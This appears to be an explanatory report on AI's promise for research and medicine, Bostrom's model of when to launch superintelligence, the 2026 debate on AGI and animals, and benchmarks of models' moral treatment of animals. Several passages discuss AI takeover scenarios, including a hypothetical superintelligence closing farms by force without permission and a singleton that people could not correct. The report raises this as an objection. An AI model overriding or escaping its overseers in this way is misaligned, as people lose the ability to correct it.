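AI could help many more people indirectly, by speeding up research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and examined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. Nobody timed them, so the figure could be well off.

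AI has sped up scientific work but has not removed the slowest steps. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Gamble reports that nearly half of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. They also reported spending a lot of time checking what AI produced, and a shift towards safer questions. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that AI helps less at the laboratory bench.

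OpenAI's researchers found a similar concentration on desk work. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. In an accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the survey had 250 respondents and asked them to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. The 98% figure therefore reflects hopes. Anthropic's comparable study, *How scientists use Claude* (2026), covers 207,000 research sessions. All three companies sell AI to scientists, and records of use can't show how many discoveries would have happened without it.

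### Amodei's forecasts

Anthropic's Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known forecast of what stronger AI could do. He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at least ten times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He expected that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine would advance as much as people alone would advance them in 50 to 100 years. That could include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling life expectancy to about 150. He described economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries as a dream scenario.

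These forecasts require research to go about ten times as fast, and the gains so far are far smaller. A scientist who does 45 hours of work in 38 hours gets about 18% more done in the same time. The AI of 2026 has solved famous problems in mathematics, which suggests that the intelligence Amodei described may not be far off. But research in biology and medicine, unlike checking a proof, often requires growing cells or recruiting patients.

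Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three to find and design it and seven to test it. If AI reduced the three years to nothing, development would still take seven years, so it would be only 1.4 times as fast. For development to be ten times as fast, testing would have to take a year or less.

Amodei anticipated this objection. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly better than nothing, so researchers need many patients to detect the difference. Trials of a drug with a dramatic effect could finish quickly, as they did for the first COVID-19 vaccines. Better simulations and measurements could also reduce the number of experiments. This argument is plausible for infections and many cancers but less convincing for ageing, because no ten-year trial can show directly that a treatment lets people live to 150. Regulators would have to rely on indirect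 signs, such as changes in the blood or in how fast organs decline.

The benefits would also have to reach people. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate from 2017 that 795 million people went hungry while a third of all food went to waste. The world already had enough food, so more intelligence alone would not have fed the hungry. Cheap medicines are easier to distribute than political power or land, so problems of distribution seem less likely to undermine Amodei's medical forecasts than his hopes for poor countries.

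### Superintelligence as a cure for suffering risks

Superintelligence could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, but Sotala and Gloor argue that it could also prevent it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition can trap a civilisation in conditions that nobody wants. Nearly everyone might gain if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to do so.
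2. Competition and evolution push a civilisation in directions that are more or less random with respect to welfare. Most random changes are for the worse, because a good life needs many things to go right and one failure can ruin it.
3. Better technology gives cruel people more power. A state could keep prisoners alive indefinitely in order to punish them, for example.
4. A singleton, meaning a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order, could prevent almost any of these outcomes.
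5. A superintelligence is the likeliest way for a singleton to form soon. A world government, or a worldwide convergence on the same values, seems much less likely.

The second step is the weakest. Markets and elections respond, though crudely, to what people want, so the changes they bring are not random. Sotala and Gloor also mention a study in which people living in slums reported more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect. They add that people can be satisfied with life and still suffer.

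The argument also doesn't rule out other solutions. Without a singleton to force them, governments agreed in the 1980s to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry could develop substitutes, and other countries could detect large-scale cheating. Someone who secretly tortured sentient programs on a private computer would be much harder to catch. A superintelligence might catch them, but probably only by watching every powerful computer in the world.

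The errors of a singleton with that much power would be very hard to correct. If its values were slightly wrong, no rival could stop it and people would have no other country to flee to. The argument therefore supports building a well-guided superintelligence, but not before developers know how to guide it.

### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk from superintelligence would be worth taking and how long people should wait for that risk to fall. He thinks building it is more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing is not safe either. The paper considers only people who are already alive, not future generations or sentient programs.

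The simplest version compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

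which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the forecast of very long lives. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of disaster today, *m*₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, define *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years is then

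*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if that comes out negative. Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

| Risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Launch once the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
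| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

A higher starting risk never shortens the wait. Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten it, and the wait is longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If the risk starts at 50% and barely falls, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, whereas if it falls by 90% a year, a short wait removes most of it.

The last column follows from the same formula and does not depend on the starting risk. When safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, someone who cared only about expected years of life would launch once the chance that everyone dies falls to about 19%. Another year of work would lower that risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would miss out on a successful launch because they died of something else that year, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

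The length of the wait depends on several assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 2.6 years. Allowing for risk aversion also tends to lengthen the wait, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, the wait gets shorter, though only up to a point.

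Bostrom's more elaborate models concern when to pause. Until developers have a system capable enough to launch, safety researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, before the easier problems run out. For many model settings, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan needs informative tests and developers who will stop when a test goes badly. The tests Bostrom models usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

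### Objections to launching early

**Future generations.** Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to the people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent, far below 97%, could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. It also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compares the paper's viewpoint to that of someone willing to kill anyone to live longer. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse it as a complete moral view, and that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The critic answers that giving them little weight is very different from not minding if humanity ends. That seems right, and even a modest concern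 for humanity's survival would lengthen many of the waits in the table.

**Keeping options open.** People who delay a launch can still go ahead later, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. This favours delay, though delay is also irreversible for those who die in the meantime. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, a temporary ban could become permanent, and computers might keep improving, making progress dangerously sudden when the pause ended. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months, which would rule out most of the waits in the table. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush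 to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Many of the benefits may not require superintelligence. MAI-DxO works with models that already exist, and specialised AI can help design drugs without being capable of a takeover. One commenter complains that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology will extend lives in the next few decades. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer to launch superintelligence, but says that it has been slow so far. In his example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a launch with a lower risk of dying first than a ten-year wait carries today. Funding longevity research is therefore attractive whether or not superintelligence turns out to be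 safe.

A patient can refuse surgery, but launching advanced AI would put everyone at risk, including people who had never heard of it. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores what the patient wants. People may care more about their children's lives, or about living in a world they understand, than about living to 1,400. Some religious and conservative people would not want such a long life.

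Even people who want only to live longer would disagree about when to launch. Bostrom's formula implies that, if 10% of the risk is removed each year, someone with ten years left to live should favour a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. He could also reply that a ban would bind people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. Neither choice can have everyone's consent, but a public decision would at least give those at risk a say, which they don't have when a few companies choose the date.

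**Fates worse than death.** Bostrom's calculation treats death as the worst possible result. Another commenter argues that a launch could leave many people in servitude they could never escape, for example if a few powerful people aligned the AI to themselves. Others reply that masters would have no economic need for servants once machines did everything better. The first commenter's supporters answer that some people enjoy dominating others, and that technology able to cure every disease could also keep a victim alive. If a failed launch gave people 1,400 years of suffering, with each year ten times as bad as a good year is good, a 9% chance of that outcome would be enough to make launching worse than never launching, even with no risk of extinction.

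## Whether AI that serves humans would serve animals

An AI could cure people's diseases, make them rich and faithfully follow their wishes, which might include cheaper chicken. Chickens would benefit only if people came to want better treatment for them, if an alternative became cheaper or tastier than chicken, or if the AI itself gave weight to chickens' welfare.

### The March 2026 debate

In the last full week of March 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Users marked how much they agreed on a sliding scale, and some wrote essays, of which the organisers counted 18 in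 their round-up, *Best of*.

The final vote leaned slightly towards disagreement. Steven Rouk, who took part, saw one cluster of votes around "mostly disagree", another around "slightly agree", and a large gap where people would have mostly agreed. Few voters were therefore confident optimists, even on a site where many users work on AI safety. Most of the other users care about animals far more than the general public does, so the vote is weak evidence of wider opinion.

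The votes are also hard to interpret. The organisers had first worded the statement with "probably", which they defined as a 70% chance. Michael Dickens, who wrote several of the essays, thought the chance was about 70% and wondered whether that put him in the exact middle of the scale. Peter Wildeford pointed out a second ambiguity in the discussion thread that Tremlett (2026) opened for the debate in *AGI & Animals*. On one reading, the statement means that whatever makes AI good for people also makes it good for animals. Wildeford doubted this, because an AI that learned today's values by imitation would not automatically adopt better ones. On the other reading, the statement only predicts what happens to animals in futures where people do well. Such futures probably include enormous economic growth and new technology, which might end factory farming whatever the AI valued. Wildeford voted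 near the middle to hedge between the two readings.

Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, estimated a roughly 30% chance that AI that goes well for people would also go well for animals. He expects that if AI goes well for people, it will probably be because developers gave it values close to those of an average person today. Those values permit factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in the wild, so indifference to animals would be part of what developers were aiming for.

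His definitions lower the figure. He counts the future as going well for humans if they are at least as well off as now, but as going well for animals only if the ratio of good to bad experiences rises meaningfully and good experiences outweigh bad ones. If AI abolished animal farming but most wild animals' lives were bad, animals would be better off than today, but the outcome would still fail his test. Someone who required only an improvement for animals could accept all his reasoning and give a much higher figure.

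Jim Buhler voted 0% without believing that animals would do badly. He argued that nobody has good grounds for a view either way, and he was answering a slightly different question: whether preventing an AI catastrophe is good for animals. His argument has four steps:

1. Animal farming would hardly exist without people in control, so keeping people in control adds at least some farmed animal suffering.
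2. Saving humanity therefore helps animals overall only if it also makes wild animals better off, and by enough to outweigh that harm.
3. People might do this by intervening in nature or by shrinking wild populations whose lives are bad. But nobody knows whether they would, or whether the results would be good.
4. So nobody should choose what to work on by assuming that AI safety helps animals, or that it harms them.

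The first step depends on what one compares the future with. If AI helps people replace farms with something kinder, animals are better off than today, but Buhler gives AI safety no credit for that, because an AI that killed everyone would have ended farming too. On that comparison, this seems right. The third step is weaker as a guide to action, because someone who has no idea whether the overall effect would be good or bad can still tell that some changes, such as a cheaper substitute for eggs, would probably help.

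Hannah McKay, who studies animal welfare at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separated the ways in which human success could reach animals. In the debate's live *AGI & Animals Symposium*, she listed five and found a reason for doubt in each:

- People who feel secure may care about more kinds of beings. But rich societies have come to express more concern for animals while also industrialising their farms.
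- There would be more money for animal welfare, if it reached people who wanted to spend it that way.
- Technology could replace farming, unless it improved farming faster.
- Better institutions might protect animals, but perhaps only if somebody wrote animals into their goals.
- The AI might work out for itself that animal suffering matters a great deal. McKay worries that it would instead share today's human values.

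Aidan Kankyoku thought there was about a 70% chance that animals would do well, but he argued that even a 10% chance of disaster for them would be far too high to ignore, just as people who work on AI safety would not relax at a 10% chance of disaster for humanity. He therefore wanted animal advocates to make AI their main concern and safety researchers to treat animals as part of their job. He also noted that future models will learn from what people write now, so a protest that changes nobody's diet might still teach a model that many people objected to factory farms.

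### Lock-in

Several of the pessimists were worried about lock-in, which happens when one set of values gains such a hold over the world that later generations can't change it. For example, an AI that had locked in the majority views of 1750 might still be protecting slavery. Moral views have so far changed partly because people argue, notice new facts and eventually die, and because no ruler has been able to prevent such change everywhere. A superintelligence that ran the world's institutions would not die, and if its makers had told it to preserve certain values, it could pass them on to its successors without error and block anyone who tried to revise them.

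Eckerström Liedholm thinks that people could have a good future even if values were locked in, but that their concern could then never spread to more animals. If values could still change, he thinks people with more leisure and no shortages might slowly extend their concern, though he does not count on it.

Lee Wall, a participant in the symposium, doubts that a state law against lab-grown meat would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Wall can more easily imagine broad intuitions becoming permanent, such as that humans matter more because they are smarter or that people should leave nature alone. Wall would also say that a future with locked-in values had gone badly for humans, because they had lost the power to change their minds. The debate's statement is much easier to accept under that definition of going badly, so some of the disagreement was only about what words meant.

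Locking in kinder values could be a mistake as well. An AI built around the animal welfare science of 2000 would probably have given crabs no weight. An AI locked into today's uncertain view of insects would keep that view even if the evidence changed.

### Automated farms

AI can monitor each animal on a farm more closely than a farmer can. Cameras estimate weight and detect limps, microphones detect coughing pigs, and software adjusts feed and ventilation. A sick animal may therefore get treatment days earlier, which benefits both the animal and the farmer.

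Whether animals gain overall depends on what the farmer does with the improvement. Suppose a shed holds 20,000 chickens, and 1,000 of them (5%) die before slaughter. If monitoring halves the death rate and nothing else changes, 500 fewer birds die. But the farmer could instead add birds until the death rate returned to 5%. If that happened at 30,000 birds, each would have a third less space, and 1,500 would die. Federica Monte raised this possibility in Tremlett's thread, as well as the possibility that animals could be bred to show less pain without necessarily feeling less.

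A system that maximises profit will detect the kinds of suffering that lose money, such as infection, which kills birds and slows their growth. Boredom may not reduce profit, and neither does the distress of a hen that can't build a nest, as long as she keeps laying. Automation also means fewer workers in the sheds, so there are fewer people to mistreat the animals or report what they see. Inspectors could use data from the same sensors if the law gave them access. Monte also hopes that AI could interpret animals' calls well enough to make their distress harder to ignore.

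*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, an essay from the same community, makes a more hopeful argument. Farmers treat animals badly mainly because good treatment costs money, according to the essay, so a very rich society could give every farmed animal a good life and hardly notice the expense. If decent housing added $1 to the price of a chicken, a household that ate 50 chickens a year would pay $50 more, which is 0.1% of a $50,000 income but only 0.01% of a $500,000 income. The essay includes the caveat that people already fail to make many improvements that would cost them almost nothing, so wealth would not be enough without a law or a change of habit.

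### Meat without animals

Ben West argues that efficient technology tends not to involve suffering. His argument applies most directly to cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks called bioreactors. Several companies have approval to sell it, but they produce very little of it.

Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) examined what AI can do about this over the next five years or so, assuming nothing as dramatic as AGI arrives. AI is well suited to the laboratory problems. Cells need a liquid with dozens of ingredients, and a company that can afford only 100 of 1,000 possible experiments can use AI to choose the most informative 100. Hoxton Farms, which cultivates fat, has a model that estimates the number of cells in a culture from ordinary images, without dyes. The French company Gourmey and a partner built a simulation of bird cells to test changes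 before paying for a real run.

Companies use such tools much less than they could. They keep their data secret, so others can't train models on it, and investors have pulled back. AI seems to help least with hostile politicians and wary customers. Conventional meat producers can also use AI, and they have more money and data. Rethink Priorities therefore calls the net effect on conventional meat ambiguous.

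McKay argued in her debate essay that AGI would have to overcome all the remaining obstacles to cultivated meat, and do so in time. Producers might need 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's current bioreactor capacity to supply just 0.3% of the meat the world is likely to eat in 2030. By her count, five American states had banned cultivated meat and three more had temporary bans. To show how the obstacles combine, she supposed a 95% chance that AGI solves the science, 85% that factories become affordable, 50% that regulators speed up, 40% that political opposition eases and 70% that consumers accept the product. Multiplied together, these give 11%. McKay offered the numbers only as an example, and multiplying them treats the steps as independent. That probably makes the result too low, because a cheap and popular product would also be harder to ban.

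Some obstacles have begun to weaken without AI. In May 2025, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, conditionally approved cultivated meat. *TAI-driven clean meat won’t solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway*, another debate essay, notes that nearly 2 billion people might otherwise have had a religious reason to refuse it.

The hardest question is what people would choose if animal and cultivated meat were both cheap. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* points out that the robots, cheap buildings and better biology that make cultivated meat affordable would also make chickens cheaper to raise. If a year's supply of meat costs a rich person $10 from animals and $10.25 from tanks, or the other way round, taste and habit will decide the choice rather than price. The essay cites a figure that only 13% of consumers would now prefer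 cultivated meat. Many people like their food to seem natural, and an AI that served them well might help them get meat from animals.

The economic advantage of growing meat in tanks also varies by animal. Tanks save the feed that an animal uses for moving around and for growing parts that nobody eats. A cow uses a lot of feed for these things, but a farmed shrimp needs less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth, so a tank would save little. Cultivated meat may therefore replace beef first and shrimp last, even though dozens of shrimp are killed for each kilogram of meat, while one cow supplies hundreds of kilograms of beef.

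| Who | What is estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The blogger Bentham's Bulldog | Cultivated meat arrives (80%) and then displaces factory farms (70%) | 56% |
| *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* | It arrives (80%) and it or something similar then supplies most meat (40%) | 32% |
| McKay, as an example only | Five obstacles all fall | 11% |
| Wall | No factory farming a century after AGI | over 85% |

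The first two estimates differ only over whether people would switch. Wall's estimate is much higher, partly because it allows a hundred years and partly because Wall expects that any process optimized purely for good food would eventually stop using animals that suffer.

People who work on AI safety tend to be even more confident. In the comments on the essay, some said they expect advanced AI to change people so much that few will have biological bodies to feed. Animal advocates replied that even if software minds spread through space, people with bodies might keep the Earth, and their farms, for a thousand years. Surveys of shoppers can't settle this dispute because it is about how strange the future will be.

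### Animal testing

Animal testing is a better case for the optimists, because everyone involved has a selfish reason to want a substitute. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), more than 90% of drugs that look safe and effective in animals are never approved for people. In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs that often behave differently in animals and in people. Companies would instead submit results from small cultures of human tissue and from computer models, including AI that predicts whether a drug is toxic.

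In December 2025 the agency followed this with draft guidance that would let companies shorten or skip six-month toxicity studies in monkeys for many antibodies. Testing one such drug can take more than 100 monkeys. The draft guidance is not binding, and a cautious company may keep running the full studies in case a regulator elsewhere asks for them.

Laboratory monkeys are expensive and predict human reactions poorly, so replacing them with a good model would save money and spare the monkeys. People have less reason to replace chicken, which is cheap and which they like. Laboratories also use far fewer animals than farms do, so replacing all laboratory animals would hardly change the total number used, even though some of them suffer far more than most.

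### Wild animals

Nearly all animals are wild, so several participants thought the answer should depend on what happens to them. An AI that served people would have less reason to help wild animals than farmed ones. Surveys that Eckerström Liedholm cites find some support for narrow kinds of help, but very little concern for animals such as rats and flies, and most people don't regard hunger and parasites in nature as anyone's problem. Markets wouldn't solve these problems as a side effect either, since nobody makes money by improving the life of a wild mouse.

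The optimists answer that people have never had the chance to help safely. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that most people feel at least a little sad when they watch hyenas eat a young gazelle alive. If they could tell a superintelligence to prevent this and keep the savannah beautiful, and it could do so on its own, even weak sympathy might be enough, though this assumes that people would think to ask.

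Rabies control in Europe is a small precedent for helping wild animals while serving humans. From the late 1970s, governments dropped baits containing rabies vaccine for wild foxes, and eliminated the disease from most of western Europe. They did it to protect people and livestock, but the foxes benefited too, because rabies is a horrible death. Fox numbers then rose in several countries, which presumably harmed the voles that foxes eat. A superintelligence might foresee such effects far better than people can, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give the voles' welfare.

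Another participant in the symposium, who writes under the name Jo, doubts that good intentions would help much. Jo thinks the total welfare of wild animals has so far depended on how people use land and hardly at all on how they feel about animals. If most wild animals have short, painful lives, a society that restored forests out of love for wildlife would do more harm than an indifferent one that paved them over. For the same reason, some participants feared an AI that carried nature to other planets because its owners loved nature. If most wild lives are good, these conclusions reverse, and Eckerström Liedholm says he is very uncertain which is true.

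### How language models treat animals

Tests of current models show what the models have learned from human writing and from their developers. AnimalHarmBench (2025), by Artūrs Kaņepājs and colleagues, tests models on about 1,850 questions taken from Reddit and 2,500 artificial ones that pair 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Other models judge whether each answer makes harm to animals more or less likely. Results differed considerably between models and between kinds of animal. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes a smaller test, with 26 questions on 13 aspects of moral reasoning about animals.

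*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models discriminate by species. The researchers gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as one praising a soft new pigskin jacket. The models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur 49% of the time and for meat 28% of the time, a pattern that roughly matches Western opinion. Newer models were no better. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

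Most people see nothing wrong with a leather jacket, so a low score here is a failure only if one already thinks most people are mistaken. But the result is relevant to the debate, because these models had become much better at serving people from one version to the next while their judgements about animals had not improved. In another part of the study, four models were given sentences about killing or eating animals to continue. They went along with 59% of those about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

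Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven AI models dilemmas that psychologists had used on people. In one set, two boats are sinking and the model can save only one. The models almost always chose to save one human over 100 dogs or pigs, and they favoured humans more strongly than American adults did. Yet when asked directly for their opinions, nearly all the models expressed less speciesist views than the average American.

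A third set of dilemmas suggests an explanation. A human and a chimpanzee are dying, and there is medicine for only one. They have the same capacity to suffer, but their stated mental capability varies. People favoured the human in every case, whereas all seven models had no preference when the two were equally capable. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models chose it and two had no preference. Most models also preferred a more capable human to a less capable one, much more strongly than people did.

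In their answers, then, these models seemed to rank beings by mental capacity. That is worrying for humans as well as chimpanzees, since a superintelligence that kept this principle would rank itself, or other advanced AI, above everyone else. It would be applying the argument from higher moral status, learned from training. The finding is tentative, though. The questions drew attention to mental capacity and offered little else to choose by, and the researchers don't know whether the models would have relied on an irrelevant trait if the questions had stressed that instead. The surveys are also well known, so they were probably in the models' training data. And choosing whom to rescue when only one can live is very different from thinking that the more intelligent being may use the other.

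A model's answers can be a poor guide to what it does, so *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. A customer asks for something like an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and doesn't mention animals. The model searches real options, including a bullfight and a flamenco show, and books one. The researchers used 13 such scenarios and varied the options' price, rating and order, for 156 bookings per model.

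Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harm to animals 64.7% of the time, about the same as the 65% expected from choosing at random. The other nine models did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They did better where an activity's effects on animals had received more publicity.

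The comparison with chance makes the models look worse than they are. The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so an agent that only tried to give customers what they asked for would also score below the 65% expected by chance. But a human-aligned AI might be that kind of agent. The models gave a bull's welfare too little weight to change a booking, even though they had not set out to harm the animal.

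Brazilek and colleagues then changed the agent's instructions so that its employer was a travel firm that favours trips good for people, animals and places, rather than a neutral booking service. The instructions named no activity to avoid, yet scores rose by 48 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models could evidently identify which options hurt animals, and they avoided those options more often when the employer seemed to care. The two oldest models improved least, and one of them, GPT-4.1, still scored only 54%. Instructions from a firm that profits from bullfights could presumably lower the scores.

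All 13 scenarios involved mammals or birds, so they didn't test how agents treat fish or shrimp. The agent also gave up nothing by choosing the flamenco show. By contrast, *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals.

### Giving animals weight in alignment

Animal-inclusive alignment would make concern for animals part of an AI's own values instead of leaving it to customers and employers. Soenke Ziesche argued for this approach in 2021. One of the two problems he described is finding out what animals want. Animals can't answer questions, but experimenters have learned a good deal from what they will work for. Hens, for example, will push through a heavy door to reach a nest. An AI that watched millions of animals might learn far more.

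The second problem is how to combine the interests of different species, since very numerous small animals could outweigh humans. There are roughly a billion mites and other soil arthropods for every person. If an AI gave each one's interests a billionth of the weight it gave a person's, together they would count for slightly more than all of humanity. Eckerström Liedholm warns of an AI that treats human extinction as a small loss in creating a better world for tiny sea creatures, a danger that an earlier writer called the "tyranny of the tiny".

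Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Adrià Moret proposed in 2023 that it should instead extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings. If it extrapolates only human wishes, what happens to animals depends on whether wiser humans would care about them, and Moret thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. Others reply that anyone who thought clearly would care about animals, so including them separately would add risk for no benefit. Neither claim can be tested, because nobody knows how to extrapolate wishes.

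In 2025, Yip Fai Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Peter Singer proposed a more modest standard, a basic level of concern under which AI should avoid harm to animals when this doesn't involve a significant sacrifice. This standard avoids most of the calculations about mites. It would change many travel bookings and perhaps some farm software, but leave most meat production unchanged because people regard giving up meat as a significant sacrifice.

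Developers have said little about animals. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review by Singer and Tse of about 70 sets of AI principles, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. They also looked at about 70 university courses on AI ethics, and the only one that discussed AI's effects on animals covered wildlife conservation. In early 2026 Anthropic added the welfare of animals and other sentient beings to the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. It is one item in a long, unranked list of things that Claude should weigh when they conflict. Kankyoku found no public evidence that any leading developer had deliberately trained a model to consider animals before that. Brazilek and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also mentions non-human welfare in its treatment of systemic risk.

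It is unclear how much one line can change a model's behavior. Claude's scores on AnimalHarmBench rose noticeably when the line appeared. Kankyoku at first attributed the rise to the line, but later to Anthropic's general practice of training models in broad values. The travel test is consistent with his later view, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, also released after the line was added, scored no higher than 40% with the neutral company.

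### Whose values, and who decides

Any of these proposals would let a few developers settle a question on which most of the world disagrees with them. Stewart believes that sympathy for animals is far more common at Anthropic than in society at large, and that animals would benefit if such a company built AGI first and gave it the company's values. A cattle farmer could reasonably object that nobody elected the company. Supporters can reply that leaving animals out isn't neutral, since a model trained on human writing will reflect some view of animals whether or not anyone chooses it. That is true, but most people share that view, so it has a claim to public consent that the developers' view lacks.

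Animal advocates also have a selfish reason for caution. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, persuaded Kankyoku that if developers began adding particular moral causes on request, every interest group would demand the same. Meat producers have much more money than animal charities and would probably win. Teaching models broad principles such as fairness and compassion might be safer, if they apply those principles to animals without prompting. The bullfight bookings suggest that they often don't, and Kankyoku has since returned to the view that some training specifically about animals is needed.

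The most serious objection is to an AI that cares about animals and acts on that concern without permission. If a superintelligence concluded that factory farming was a moral catastrophe and closed every farm by force, that would be an AI takeover, even if it was right about the farms. People would then be unable to correct it if it was wrong about something else. Tremlett therefore prefers an AI that lets people correct it to one with fixed values, because today's values are probably mistaken in ways nobody has noticed. Stewart worries that an obedient AI would carry out the wishes of its owners, most of whom eat meat, and that its owners might never develop better ones.

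A developer can give an AI some concern for animals without letting it overrule anyone. Eckerström Liedholm favours general guidance over rigid rules, and thinks that forbidding a model to help plan meals containing meat would annoy users and might teach the model to follow rules blindly. If a customer were choosing between a bullfight and a flamenco show, an assistant with the basic concern that Tse and colleagues describe would mention what happens to the bull. It would book the flamenco show if the customer was happy with either, and the bullfight if the customer insisted.

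## How the risks and benefits are weighed

Advanced AI could kill everyone, exploit living beings, or make people healthier and richer than they have ever been. To compare these possibilities, analysts usually start with expected value. They multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5, so it is a good buy at $3 for anyone who can afford to lose $3. For AI, people disagree about both the probabilities and the values.

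### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Suppose also that if a takeover happens, there is a 25% chance that everyone dies, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate, and a 2% chance that the AI exploits people on a large scale, which is an invented figure. The overall chance is then 5% for extinction and 0.4% for exploitation. Extinction is 12.5 times as likely, so exploitation adds more to the expected harm only if it is more than 12.5 times as bad.

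| Takeover | Extinction, given takeover | Exploitation, given takeover | Overall chances | Exploitation matters more if it is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 2% | 5% and 0.4% | 12.5 |
| 5% | 25% | 2% | 1.25% and 0.1% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 85% | 2% | 17% and 0.4% | 42.5 |
| 20% | 25% | 10% | 5% and 2% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.1% | 5% and 0.02% | 250 |

The chance of a takeover has no effect on the last column, because it raises or lowers both risks together. People who disagree about whether AI will take over can still agree on which result of a takeover to fear more. The factor depends heavily on the chance of exploitation, the number with the least evidence behind it.

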